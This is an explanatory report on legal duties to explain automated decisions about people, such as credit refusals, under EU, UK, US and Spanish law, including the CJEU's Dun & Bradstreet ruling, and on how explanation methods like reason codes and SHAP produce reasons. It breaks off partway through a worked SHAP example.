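# Legal duties to explain AI decisions that use personal data, and the measurement of explanation coverage

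## Automated decisions, personal data and the explanations people receive

Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities use software to make decisions about people based on their personal data. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere require many of these organisations to tell people how they use the data and, for some decisions, to explain the result. When the software is too complex for anyone to follow, organisations often use explainable AI, a family of methods that produce reasons for a system's output. Lawyers, engineers and psychologists check different things when they judge whether an explanation is good enough.

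A refused loan shows the differences. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, publishes sample letters for lenders who turn an applicant down. One form in its *Appendix C to Part 1002* is for lenders that use credit scoring. The lender tells the applicant that a scoring system gave points to the items in the application and that the total was too low. Four sample reasons follow: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the credit bureau report. If a self-employed decorator receives this letter, what would show that the lender has met its duty to explain?

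The lender might produce a record that it posted the letter. Its lawyer might compare the letter with the regulation, under which proper use of the form is enough. An engineer would want to know whether those four items actually lowered the decorator's score. Somebody could also ask the decorator, who may not know whether "type of occupation" refers to decorating or to working for herself. US rules do not require the lender to clarify this. According to the CFPB, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would have told her more.

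### The people, the data and the model

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name, as well as a location record or an online identifier if it points to someone, even indirectly. The EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR, but its member states agreed in October 2026 to keep this definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The decorator is the affected person, the individual whose data the lender processes and about whom it makes a decision. The GDPR calls this person the "data subject".

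The lender is the controller, which the same article defines as the party that decides why and how to process the data, so it must give the decorator the information. It keeps that duty even if it buys the scoring software from another firm, though it may then struggle to meet it. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on an EU website, points out that an organisation cannot disclose information it does not have.

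Profiling is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was its data protection regulator until September 2026. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), describes an insurer whose software analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe" and turns the class into a risk score. Producing the score is profiling. If the insurer then uses the score to set the premium without meaningful human involvement, it has made an automated decision.

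"Automated decision" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and it must come solely from automated processing. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a standard example. A video service's suggestion of what to watch next usually falls outside the definition. So does a shop's card machine that rejects a type of card, because a person made that rule in advance and the machine only applies it. Involving a clerk at the lender would take a credit refusal out of the category only if the clerk played a real part in the decision. The clerk would need the authority to change the result and enough training to understand the system, and would have to look at the applicant's case before the refusal took effect. Spot checks on a sample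 of cases do not count, since most applicants' cases would never be checked.

The model is the part of the system that turns facts about an applicant into a result, here a score. Each kind of fact it uses, such as income or the number of missed payments, is called a feature. Developers commonly train a model by running a program that adjusts it until it captures the patterns in past cases, such as former customers' repayment histories. The decorator's refusal therefore depends on both her own personal data and that of earlier borrowers. She can check her own data for mistakes. Mistakes in the earlier borrowers' data may also have affected her score, but she has no practical way to find them.

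### Notices and explanations

A notice is general information about processing, which a controller gives to everyone before or when it uses their data. An explanation is an account of how a particular result about one person was reached. The sample letter contains some of each. Its description of a scoring system based on many customers' repayment histories would apply to any applicant, including those the lender accepted. Only the list of reasons is specific to the person receiving the letter.

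The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) states that after an automated decision, controllers must give the person "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", and that repeating the privacy notice is not enough. The ICO suggests that a loan applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. An applicant who knew the period might notice that the lender had looked only at a bad year and missed the good one that followed, which a general description of credit scoring could not have shown.

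Besides giving the notice and the information after a decision, a controller must answer requests that people make under the right of access. Someone who asks is entitled to much the same information about automated decisions as the notice contains. According to the ICO's *What rights do people have?*, the answer should also cover automated decisions that the controller has already made about that person. These three obligations are separate, and the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* makes clear that a controller must meet all of them.

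The ICO released these pages on automated decisions as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026, and the wording may change. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, as the UK government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The contents page of the Information Commission's Office's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

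Regulators also use "explanation" more loosely. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, including who is responsible for a system and what its makers did about fairness, and divides each into process-based and outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation covers good governance, such as how the organisation chose its data or tested for bias. Much of it would be the same for everybody and could go in a notice. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision, and is the kind that fits the definition above.

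The difference matters because people act on the reasons they receive. The ICO names two main uses. A person who thinks the decision is wrong can challenge it, and one who accepts it can work out what to change to do better next time. Researchers use "contestability" for a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed, and "recourse" for a change the person can actually make to get a different result. Some reasons in the decorator's letter are more useful for these purposes than others. "Insufficient bank references" gives her something to dispute if she supplied plenty, and something to fix if she did not. "Type of occupation" gives her little to dispute and little to fix unless she changes careers.

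### Models that people can read and models that need a separate method

How hard it is to find the reasons depends on the model. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the field into two parts. One is self-interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read directly. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of questions, so an employee can follow the decorator's application through it and see which answers led to the refusal. Similarly, a scorecard adds up points for each feature, so anyone who has the card can see where an applicant lost points.

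Other models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by eye. For these models, the controller needs a post-hoc explanation, which usually comes from separate software. This software often needs only to submit inputs to the model and read the outputs. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which assign each feature a share of the result. A counterfactual explanation instead names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, for instance that the lender would have approved the loan if the decorator's income had been higher by a stated amount.

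A readable model serves as its own explanation, so an employee can explain a decision accurately by copying out the relevant branch. A post-hoc explanation is one program's description of another and can be wrong. This is the main reason the choice of model matters to the person who gets the letter, and it contributes to a long-running dispute about accuracy. Some researchers hold that making a model readable makes its decisions less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues cite against this view, argues that in many cases it does not, and that for high-stakes decisions a controller should avoid an unreadable model unless it can prove that no readable one is as accurate.

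Readability has limits, though. A decision tree with thousands of branches is readable only in principle. A letter that gives four reasons is a selection, whatever the model, because someone decided how many to include.

### Four questions about one letter

The possible answers to the decorator's case come down to four questions. Did the controller send something? Did it contain what the law requires? Was it true of the model? Did the reader understand it? Phillips and colleagues keep three of these apart. In their scheme a system may supply an explanation that is neither correct nor intelligible, and accuracy and intelligibility are further properties, each with its own tests. The question about required content comes from the law. (Their remaining principle, that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output, bears more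 on the decision than on the letter.)

An auditor can check whether the controller sent something by matching its list of automated decisions against the letters that went out and counting the decisions with no letter. The ICO expects there to be none, since a controller must inform people about every automated decision it makes about them. The check only works if the list is complete. A lender that treats its refusals as human decisions because a clerk clicks "confirm" will leave them off the list, and the auditor will not notice if those applicants received no letter.

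A legal reading checks whether a letter contains what the law requires by comparing it with a list of items drawn from statutes, rulings and official guidance. For information about the logic of a decision, *Transparency towards Stakeholders* proposes the inputs that the system considers, some indication of how different inputs could lead to different outcomes, and whether the output takes effect directly or goes to a person as a recommendation. The ICO would add whether data from another organisation influenced the decision, and how to contest it. This check is inexpensive because it needs no access to the model, but for the same reason it cannot catch a false statement. Under the CFPB's rules, a lender that considers only references from banks must give the reason as "insufficient bank references" and may not tick "insufficient credit references" just because it is the closest item on the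 printed list. A lawyer who saw only the letters would find both equally complete and could not tell which was right.

Checking how accurately an explanation reflects what a model did requires examining the model. Researchers call this accuracy faithfulness, or fidelity. A tester can change or remove the features that the explanation presents as important and see whether the output changes, or use the explanation as a small model and check whether it gives the same results as the original. Researchers can also prove mathematically what a given type of explanation can guarantee for any model of a certain kind.

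Phillips and colleagues treat the faithfulness of an explanation as separate from the correctness of the decision, though the two are easy to confuse. If the credit bureau has mixed up the decorator with a namesake who is deep in debt, a letter that gives those debts as the reason for the refusal is faithful, even though the refusal is a mistake. It is also about the most useful letter she could get, because it shows her exactly what to contest.

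Comprehension is what a recipient can correctly say, predict or do after reading an explanation, and evidence of it can only come from readers. An experimenter might describe another applicant and ask the recipient to predict whether the system would accept that person. Researchers call this ability simulatability. Other experimenters give people a task and measure how well and how fast they do it with the explanation in hand. Many only ask for a rating, which is weaker evidence because a person can be satisfied with a reason she has misread. Interviews and surveys are better for finding out what people wanted to know. Comprehension also depends on the reader. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* recommends disclosure in layers, so that a layperson is not overwhelmed by technical detail and a specialist at a consumer organisation can still ask for it.

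An explanation that does well on one question does not necessarily do well on the others, and sometimes doing well on one makes the others harder. A full account of a model may be accurate but too hard for most readers to follow, while a short one may be clear because it leaves so much out. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which everyone understands at once but which doesn't explain why the forecasters issued it. That omission is reasonable for a tornado warning. In the decorator's case, the danger is a letter that is clear but false, which might lead her to spend a year collecting bank references that earn her no points.

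People nevertheless confuse these questions, partly because of the vocabulary. Transparency can mean only that information is available, as *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes, whereas explainability implies that a person can understand it. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (2021) goes further and criticizes much of the research on explainable AI for treating an explanation as the product of making a system explainable, and as the same for every user. The paper argues that explaining is a separate act that has to start from what a particular user needs.

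"Explanation coverage" has no agreed meaning. Depending on the author, it may mean the percentage of decisions for which an explanation was sent, of legally required items that an explanation contains, or of inputs that an explanation method can handle. In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), it means how well an explanation answers a set of relevant questions. A lender that reports complete coverage may therefore mean only that every refused applicant got a letter.

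## Legal texts and court rulings on what must be explained

The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, spreads the duties to explain automated decisions over Articles 12 to 15 and 22, and mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. Lawyers argued for years about whether these passages together create a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled that they do. Newer laws on AI and consumer credit overlap with the GDPR.

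### The articles and the preamble

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to an automated decision unless it is necessary for a contract with them, authorised by EU or national law, or based on their explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must provide safeguards that at least let the applicant bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation.

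Three other articles, in almost identical words, require a controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance of the processing and its expected consequences for the person. Article 13(2)(f) requires this in a notice when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14(2)(g) does so when it gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit bureau. Article 15(1)(h) applies when the person asks, which can be after a decision.

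Article 12(1) requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access, and to use clear and plain language. Under Article 12(3), a controller normally has one month to answer a request.

Recital 71, a numbered paragraph in the preamble, lists the safeguards that should accompany an automated decision, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The matching list in Article 22 omits this right. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

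### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that a recital cannot bind a controller, and that the legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation into the binding text and decided against it. That left the duty to disclose the "logic involved" as a possible basis for the right. Since a notice under Article 13 or 14 comes before the decision, it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so on their reading it requires no more than that, even when a rejected loan applicant asks why the lender turned her down.

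Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). In their view, information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and the test is whether it helps her exercise her rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and specific information are so easy to separate. If a system always gives the same output for the same inputs, a person can work out her own result from a full enough account of how the system works.

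*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2024) surveys national court cases. Drawing on this survey, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that courts have seldom required a detailed reconstruction of how a result came about. An Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure only of the weights that a system gives its factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. When some claimants asked for source code or the exact formula behind a credit score, the courts weighed the claimants' interests against the companies' commercial interests and concluded that a person need not receive enough information to recalculate the score.

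A model's weights across all cases can mislead the person who receives them. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in general, but credit history decides one applicant's case. If that applicant knew only the general weights, she would conclude that she needed to earn more.

### SCHUFA and the credit agency's score

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which could have left people who were refused loans without an explanation. The lender does not know how the agency arrived at the score, and the agency could argue that it has decided nothing and therefore owes no information about the logic.

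On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21), that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The agency must then explain the logic behind its scores. A separate case from Vienna, on how much an agency must explain, was already pending before the Court.

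### The EUR 10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns a woman, identified as CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract in Austria that would have cost EUR 10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK her score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the court ruled that this was too little for her to understand how D&B had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour.

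D&B's answer also showed clear signs of being untrue. The information it sent, including the score, showed CK to have very good credit standing, but the operator had acted on an assessment that rated her as unfit for a bill of EUR 10 a month. Someone checking D&B's answer against a list of required items could still have marked the score and the description of the method as present.

The 2019 judgment became final, but D&B sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to specify what D&B must hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

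- the personal data that D&B had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value D&B had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in a certain age band counts alike.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer. With all of this information, CK or someone advising her could have redone the calculation and looked for inconsistencies. The Vienna court agreed that CK could not verify the answer with less. It reasoned that the right of access would be useless if people could not verify what they received, because any controller could send false information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

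### What the Court required

The Court first compared the word "meaningful" across the official language versions. The Dutch version refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. The English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller must provide information that is both relevant and intelligible.

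The CJEU relied more on the purpose of the right. It held that people are entitled to information under Article 15(1)(h) mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3) to state their view and contest the decision. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. Recital 71 supported this reading, and the Court concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This rejects the main conclusion of Wachter and colleagues, though not their point about recitals, since the Court located the right in a binding article and used the recital to interpret it.

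Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach a specific result. The word "actually" mattered for CK because, if the Vienna court confirmed that two different results existed, D&B would have to explain how it had obtained the unfavourable one and why it differed from the one it had sent her. If D&B had also withheld the profile on which the operator relied, CK could demand it, since data that a controller generates about a person are that person's personal data.

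### Why a formula alone fails

In paragraph 59, the Court ruled that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because they are not concise and intelligible enough.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose an agency calculates a score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant expressed as a number, and each w is the weight that the agency gives it. CK cannot tell from the formula alone what the agency entered for her or what total she needed. Even with all the numbers, she would still have to work out which terms brought her below the required total and what they represented. Many models are also much more complicated than a sum. The Court made the controller responsible for this work and added, in paragraph 61, that complexity does not relieve it of the duty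 to explain.

The same paragraph requires the controller to describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her personal data the procedure used. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release does not bind the Court, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better, because a list of the data would hardly explain a procedure.

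In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that for profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. For instance, D&B might write that it would have rated CK as creditworthy if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. A reader needs no mathematics to understand this, and it reveals little of D&B's method.

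The Court left the decision to the Vienna court and presented the counterfactual as one possibility among others, so controllers cannot assume that every counterfactual will be accepted. Some would serve only some of the purposes of an explanation. For example, if D&B told CK that it would have accepted her had she been ten years older, she might have grounds to contest the decision as discriminatory, but she could not change her age to get a different result. She would also have to trust D&B's statement, since she could not run the software with a different age.

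The Court's answer on verification gave the Vienna court less than it had hoped for. CK can check whether her personal data are correct, because the opening words of Article 15(1) entitle her to see them. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or recognise a right to test an explanation against other people's scores.

### Trade secrets

The CJEU also considered D&B's trade secret defence. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal such a secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit a blanket exclusion, because access and secrecy must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

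Under paragraph 76, a controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but under recital 63 the person should not be refused all information.

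The Vienna court had also asked whether an authority or court could use the confidential material to check, on the person's behalf, that the explanation was accurate. The Court's answer covers only how much to disclose. A data protection authority could make such a check, because Article 58 of the GDPR empowers it to obtain all the information it needs for its tasks, but the judgment does not oblige it to do so.

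### Whether the ruling helps people to contest decisions

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. Metikoš acknowledges that it clarifies how explanations should enable people to contest a decision and requires explanations to be understandable. Metikoš objects that the Court excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure, which makes it harder for individuals to assess a system independently.

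CK's case supports the complaint about the burden. The dispute was over a contract worth EUR 120 a year, yet more than five years passed between the judgment in her favour and the CJEU's ruling. Even then the case had to go back to Vienna, because the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Few people would go to this trouble, and a controller that claims a trade secret can at least delay giving an explanation.

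The Court's ruling has considerable merit, however. A formula would have helped few people in CK's position, and a controller could have complied formally by sending one without explaining anything. Blanket secrecy rules like the Austrian one are no longer an obstacle. The judgment also leaves more room for technical disclosure than Metikoš's summary suggests. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough, not that a controller may always withhold it, and it read Article 15(1)(h) as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure. But paragraph 60 quotes regulators' guidance that a controller need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm.

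Metikoš's criticism is strongest where it concerns checking whether an explanation is accurate. Before the litigation began, CK had received an explanation, "equal weighting", that anyone could understand but that did not fit the decision. A standard that mainly requires intelligibility does not help a person detect such a mismatch unless she happens to know, as CK did, that the result contradicts the explanation.

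### The AI Act and the consumer credit directive

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an express right to explanation in Article 86. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page, gives the current text. The duty falls on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system, and the right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III to the Act. That list includes systems for employment, education and access to essential services, among them credit scoring. (Article 86 leaves out one group on the list, the systems for critical infrastructure.)

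Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, on consumer credit, creates a separate right for borrowers. Member states have had to apply the directive through national legislation since 20 November 2026.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An automated decision | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
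| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer | The lender |
| What the person receives | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026, subject to the doubts below | 20 November 2026 |

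In practice, these laws differ most in what triggers the duty to explain. If a clerk at a lender seriously considers an application and uses a score as one input among several, the refusal is probably not an automated decision, and Article 15(1)(h) may not help the applicant. Article 86 could still apply, because a decision made by a person can be based on a system's output. The credit directive's threshold is lower still, since some automated processing in the assessment is enough.

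Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide that right elsewhere. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, where Article 18(8) applies instead. This is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan, because both provisions entitle the applicant to a clear account of how the lender used the system and how this affected the decision. Article 86 appears to offer her nothing that she could not get from the lender under Article 18(8).

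It goes too far as a statement about all credit, because the words "to the extent" limit the displacement to cases that the directive covers. The directive protects consumers, people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession. The self-employed decorator could not rely on it if she wanted a loan for her van and ladders. If a clerk had played a real part in refusing that loan, Article 86 might be her only route to an explanation. If the refusal was fully automated, the GDPR already gives her a right to an explanation after the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, so Article 86 again does not apply. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and may have limited practical effect.

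More broadly, Górski objects that all these rights can end in "regulatory fiction", formal compliance that has no real effect. For example, a lender could use an explanation method to tell an applicant that her age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. Such methods help developers find faults in a model, but Górski argues that a consumer needs a justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions and connects them in an argument that she can answer. Górski compares this with a court judgment, which nobody expects to describe the activity of the judge's neurons.

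The criticism of raw technical output is persuasive and consistent with the Court's rejection of bare formulas. But the evidence Górski cites comes largely from lawyers who struggled with such output, and it shows little about how credit applicants cope with a well-written version. A justification can also misstate why a decision was made. Judges can give reasons that differ from their real ones, and appeal courts review the stated reasons on their merits. If a lender's software refuses an applicant because of her postcode and an employee then writes a sound argument about her income, she will contest the wrong reason. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a justification can supplement a faithful explanation but cannot replace it.

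### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

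Article 86 still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026, because the amending regulation did not postpone it. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended provision on dates, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* both confirm that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation does not change its wording. Austria's social ministry gave the same date in a consumer manual before the amendments (Sozialministerium, 2025).

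It is less certain whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6(2), which classifies the systems on that list as high-risk, is one of the postponed provisions. An applicant could argue that the right already applies because Article 86 refers directly to the list, and the list exists. A deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies in December 2027. The text supports both readings, so a court will have to decide between them.

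Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this limit also covers Article 86, so a lender that keeps an unchanged scoring system from 2026 might never owe an explanation under the Act. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

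The Omnibus also proposes changes to the GDPR that are not yet law. According to the Luxembourg law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, they would let controllers refuse excessive access requests or charge a fee for them, and would exempt some low-risk processing, but not profiling, from notices. The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them.

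The member states have resisted some of this. A compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) prepared for a meeting on 27 February dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the AI part became law in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The member states agreed on their position only in October. The articles that the CJEU interpreted stay as they are until the member states reach agreement with the Parliament.

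### Rules in Spain, the United States and the United Kingdom

Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, dated 9 September and in force since 5 October 2026, requires employers to tell each worker in writing that they use automated decision systems. If a system feeds into decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, employers must also explain its guidelines, criteria and operating rules. Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*, reports that new staff must receive this information before they start and that existing staff can request it, after which the employer has 30 working days to provide it. Employers may cover some other items in the decree by referring to the law or a collective agreement, but they must set out this information in concrete terms. The notice describes the system but does not explain individual decisions, such as why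 a worker got fewer shifts last week. A worker would still need the GDPR or another rule on individual decisions to get that explanation.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused credit applicant to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Its implementing regulation requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex model does not excuse vague reasons. It withdrew those circulars in May 2025. The statutory duty remains, but lenders and applicants can no longer rely on the agency's guidance on how that duty applies to AI.

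Wider rules will apply in two US states from 1 January 2027, under Colorado's SB 26-189 and regulations made under California's privacy law. The California regulations cover automated decisions on matters such as lending, housing and employment. On request, a business will have to give a consumer enough information about the system's logic for her to understand how it processed her data to produce its output.

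The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. UK controllers may now make automated decisions more freely, except with sensitive data such as health records. They must let the person comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. They must also give the person information after each decision, a safeguard that the EU's Article 22 does not list.

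### Criteria that a tester could apply

An auditor can check several of these requirements directly, such as whether a controller answered within a month or whether a Spanish employer kept the proof of delivery that the decree requires. For content, a lawyer could check any letter against the list in regulators' guidance on automated decisions, which Górski quotes. Under that guidance, a controller should state the categories of data it uses, why they are pertinent, how it builds a profile, why the profile is relevant to the decision, and how it uses the profile to decide about the person.

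The phrase "actually applied" calls for a test of faithfulness. The Court's suggestion about changed data makes this test unusually easy for anyone with access to the model. If D&B claims that two years at the same address would have changed the result, a tester can enter two years, change nothing else and see whether the result changes.

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, interpreted the intelligibility requirement in its *Guidelines on transparency* (2018), known as WP260. Under the guidelines, information is intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. Controllers should know something about the people whose data they collect and use this knowledge to judge what those people are likely to understand. A controller that is unsure can test the information, for example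 with user panels or readability tests, or by consulting consumer groups.

This standard is helpful because it stops a lender from relying on its data scientists' judgment that a letter is clear. The audience for credit refusals is applicants, so a fair panel would include people whom lenders tend to refuse. But the guidelines recommend panels only as an option, and a letter can pass on average even if many of its readers misunderstand it. Readability tests are weaker still because they measure features such as sentence length, so "We gave your data equal weighting" would score very well despite explaining little.

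The CJEU said the explanation should help people contest decisions, which suggests a more demanding test, although the Court did not propose one. A tester could give a panel letters about cases that contain a known error, such as another person's debt, and count how many readers find the error and can state an objection. An explanation might do badly on this test even if every reader called it clear.

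No provision quoted here sets a numerical threshold for an adequate explanation. The numbers in the rules are mostly time limits. The closest is a remark in the official commentary on the US credit regulation that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but this is advice about length. Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines specify what share of a model's behaviour an explanation must account for, or what share of a panel must understand it. If 30 of 50 refused applicants can correctly say why the lender turned them down, the lender has to decide whether that is enough, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

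## How explanation methods produce reasons for a person

The CJEU requires controllers to explain the procedure they actually applied, but it does not prescribe a way of finding the reasons. A scoring system usually produces a single number, so before a lender can write a letter explaining a refusal, someone has to work out which facts about the applicant led to that number. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different reasons for the same refusal even if all of them are correct.

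*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global explanations, which describe how a model works across all cases. An applicant who is refused mainly needs a local explanation.

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose the decorator applies to a second lender, whose scorecard uses three features:

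score = 500 + 4 × income in thousands of euros − 60 × missed payments + 10 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone with 600 points or more. Its applicants average EUR 30,000 in income, 0.5 missed payments and five years at the same address, which together score 640 points. The decorator earns EUR 28,000, has missed one payment and moved house two years ago. She scores 500 + 112 − 60 + 20 = 572 points, so the lender refuses her.

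### Scorecards and reason codes

With a scorecard, the lender can find reasons by calculating the difference between the decorator's points and the average applicant's points for each feature.

| | Average applicant | Decorator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Income | 120 | 112 | −8 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −60 | −30 |
| Years at address | 50 | 20 | −30 |
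| Total | 640 | 572 | −68 |

Each feature has a reason code, a short label that the lender's software links to a stock sentence. The software picks the largest differences and prints the matching sentences. The decorator's letter would list her missed payment and her short time at the address as joint main reasons, and income as a much weaker third reason.

This result depends on the comparison group. Under the official commentary on the US credit regulation, a lender may compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the people who barely pass earn EUR 33,000 on average, have missed one payment and have lived at their address for three years, which gives them 602 points. Compared with them, the decorator loses 20 points on income, 10 on her address and none on missed payments. Income is now the main reason, and the letter no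 longer mentions the missed payment, although the scorecard and the decision have not changed.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Subtraction works here because the scorecard adds up three separate amounts. In many models, however, the features interact. For example, a missed payment might lower the score more if the applicant has also just moved, and then it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the payment and how much to the move.

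In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the similar problem of dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his solution to models in 2017 under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The calculation starts with the average applicant's values, replaces them with the decorator's one feature at a time, and measures how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the features and averages each feature's changes.

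As a formula, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. n is the total number of features, and |S| is the number in the group. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the decorator's values and all others have the average applicant's. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

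For income, there are four groups to consider:

| Features already replaced | Score before replacing income | Score after | Change | Weight |
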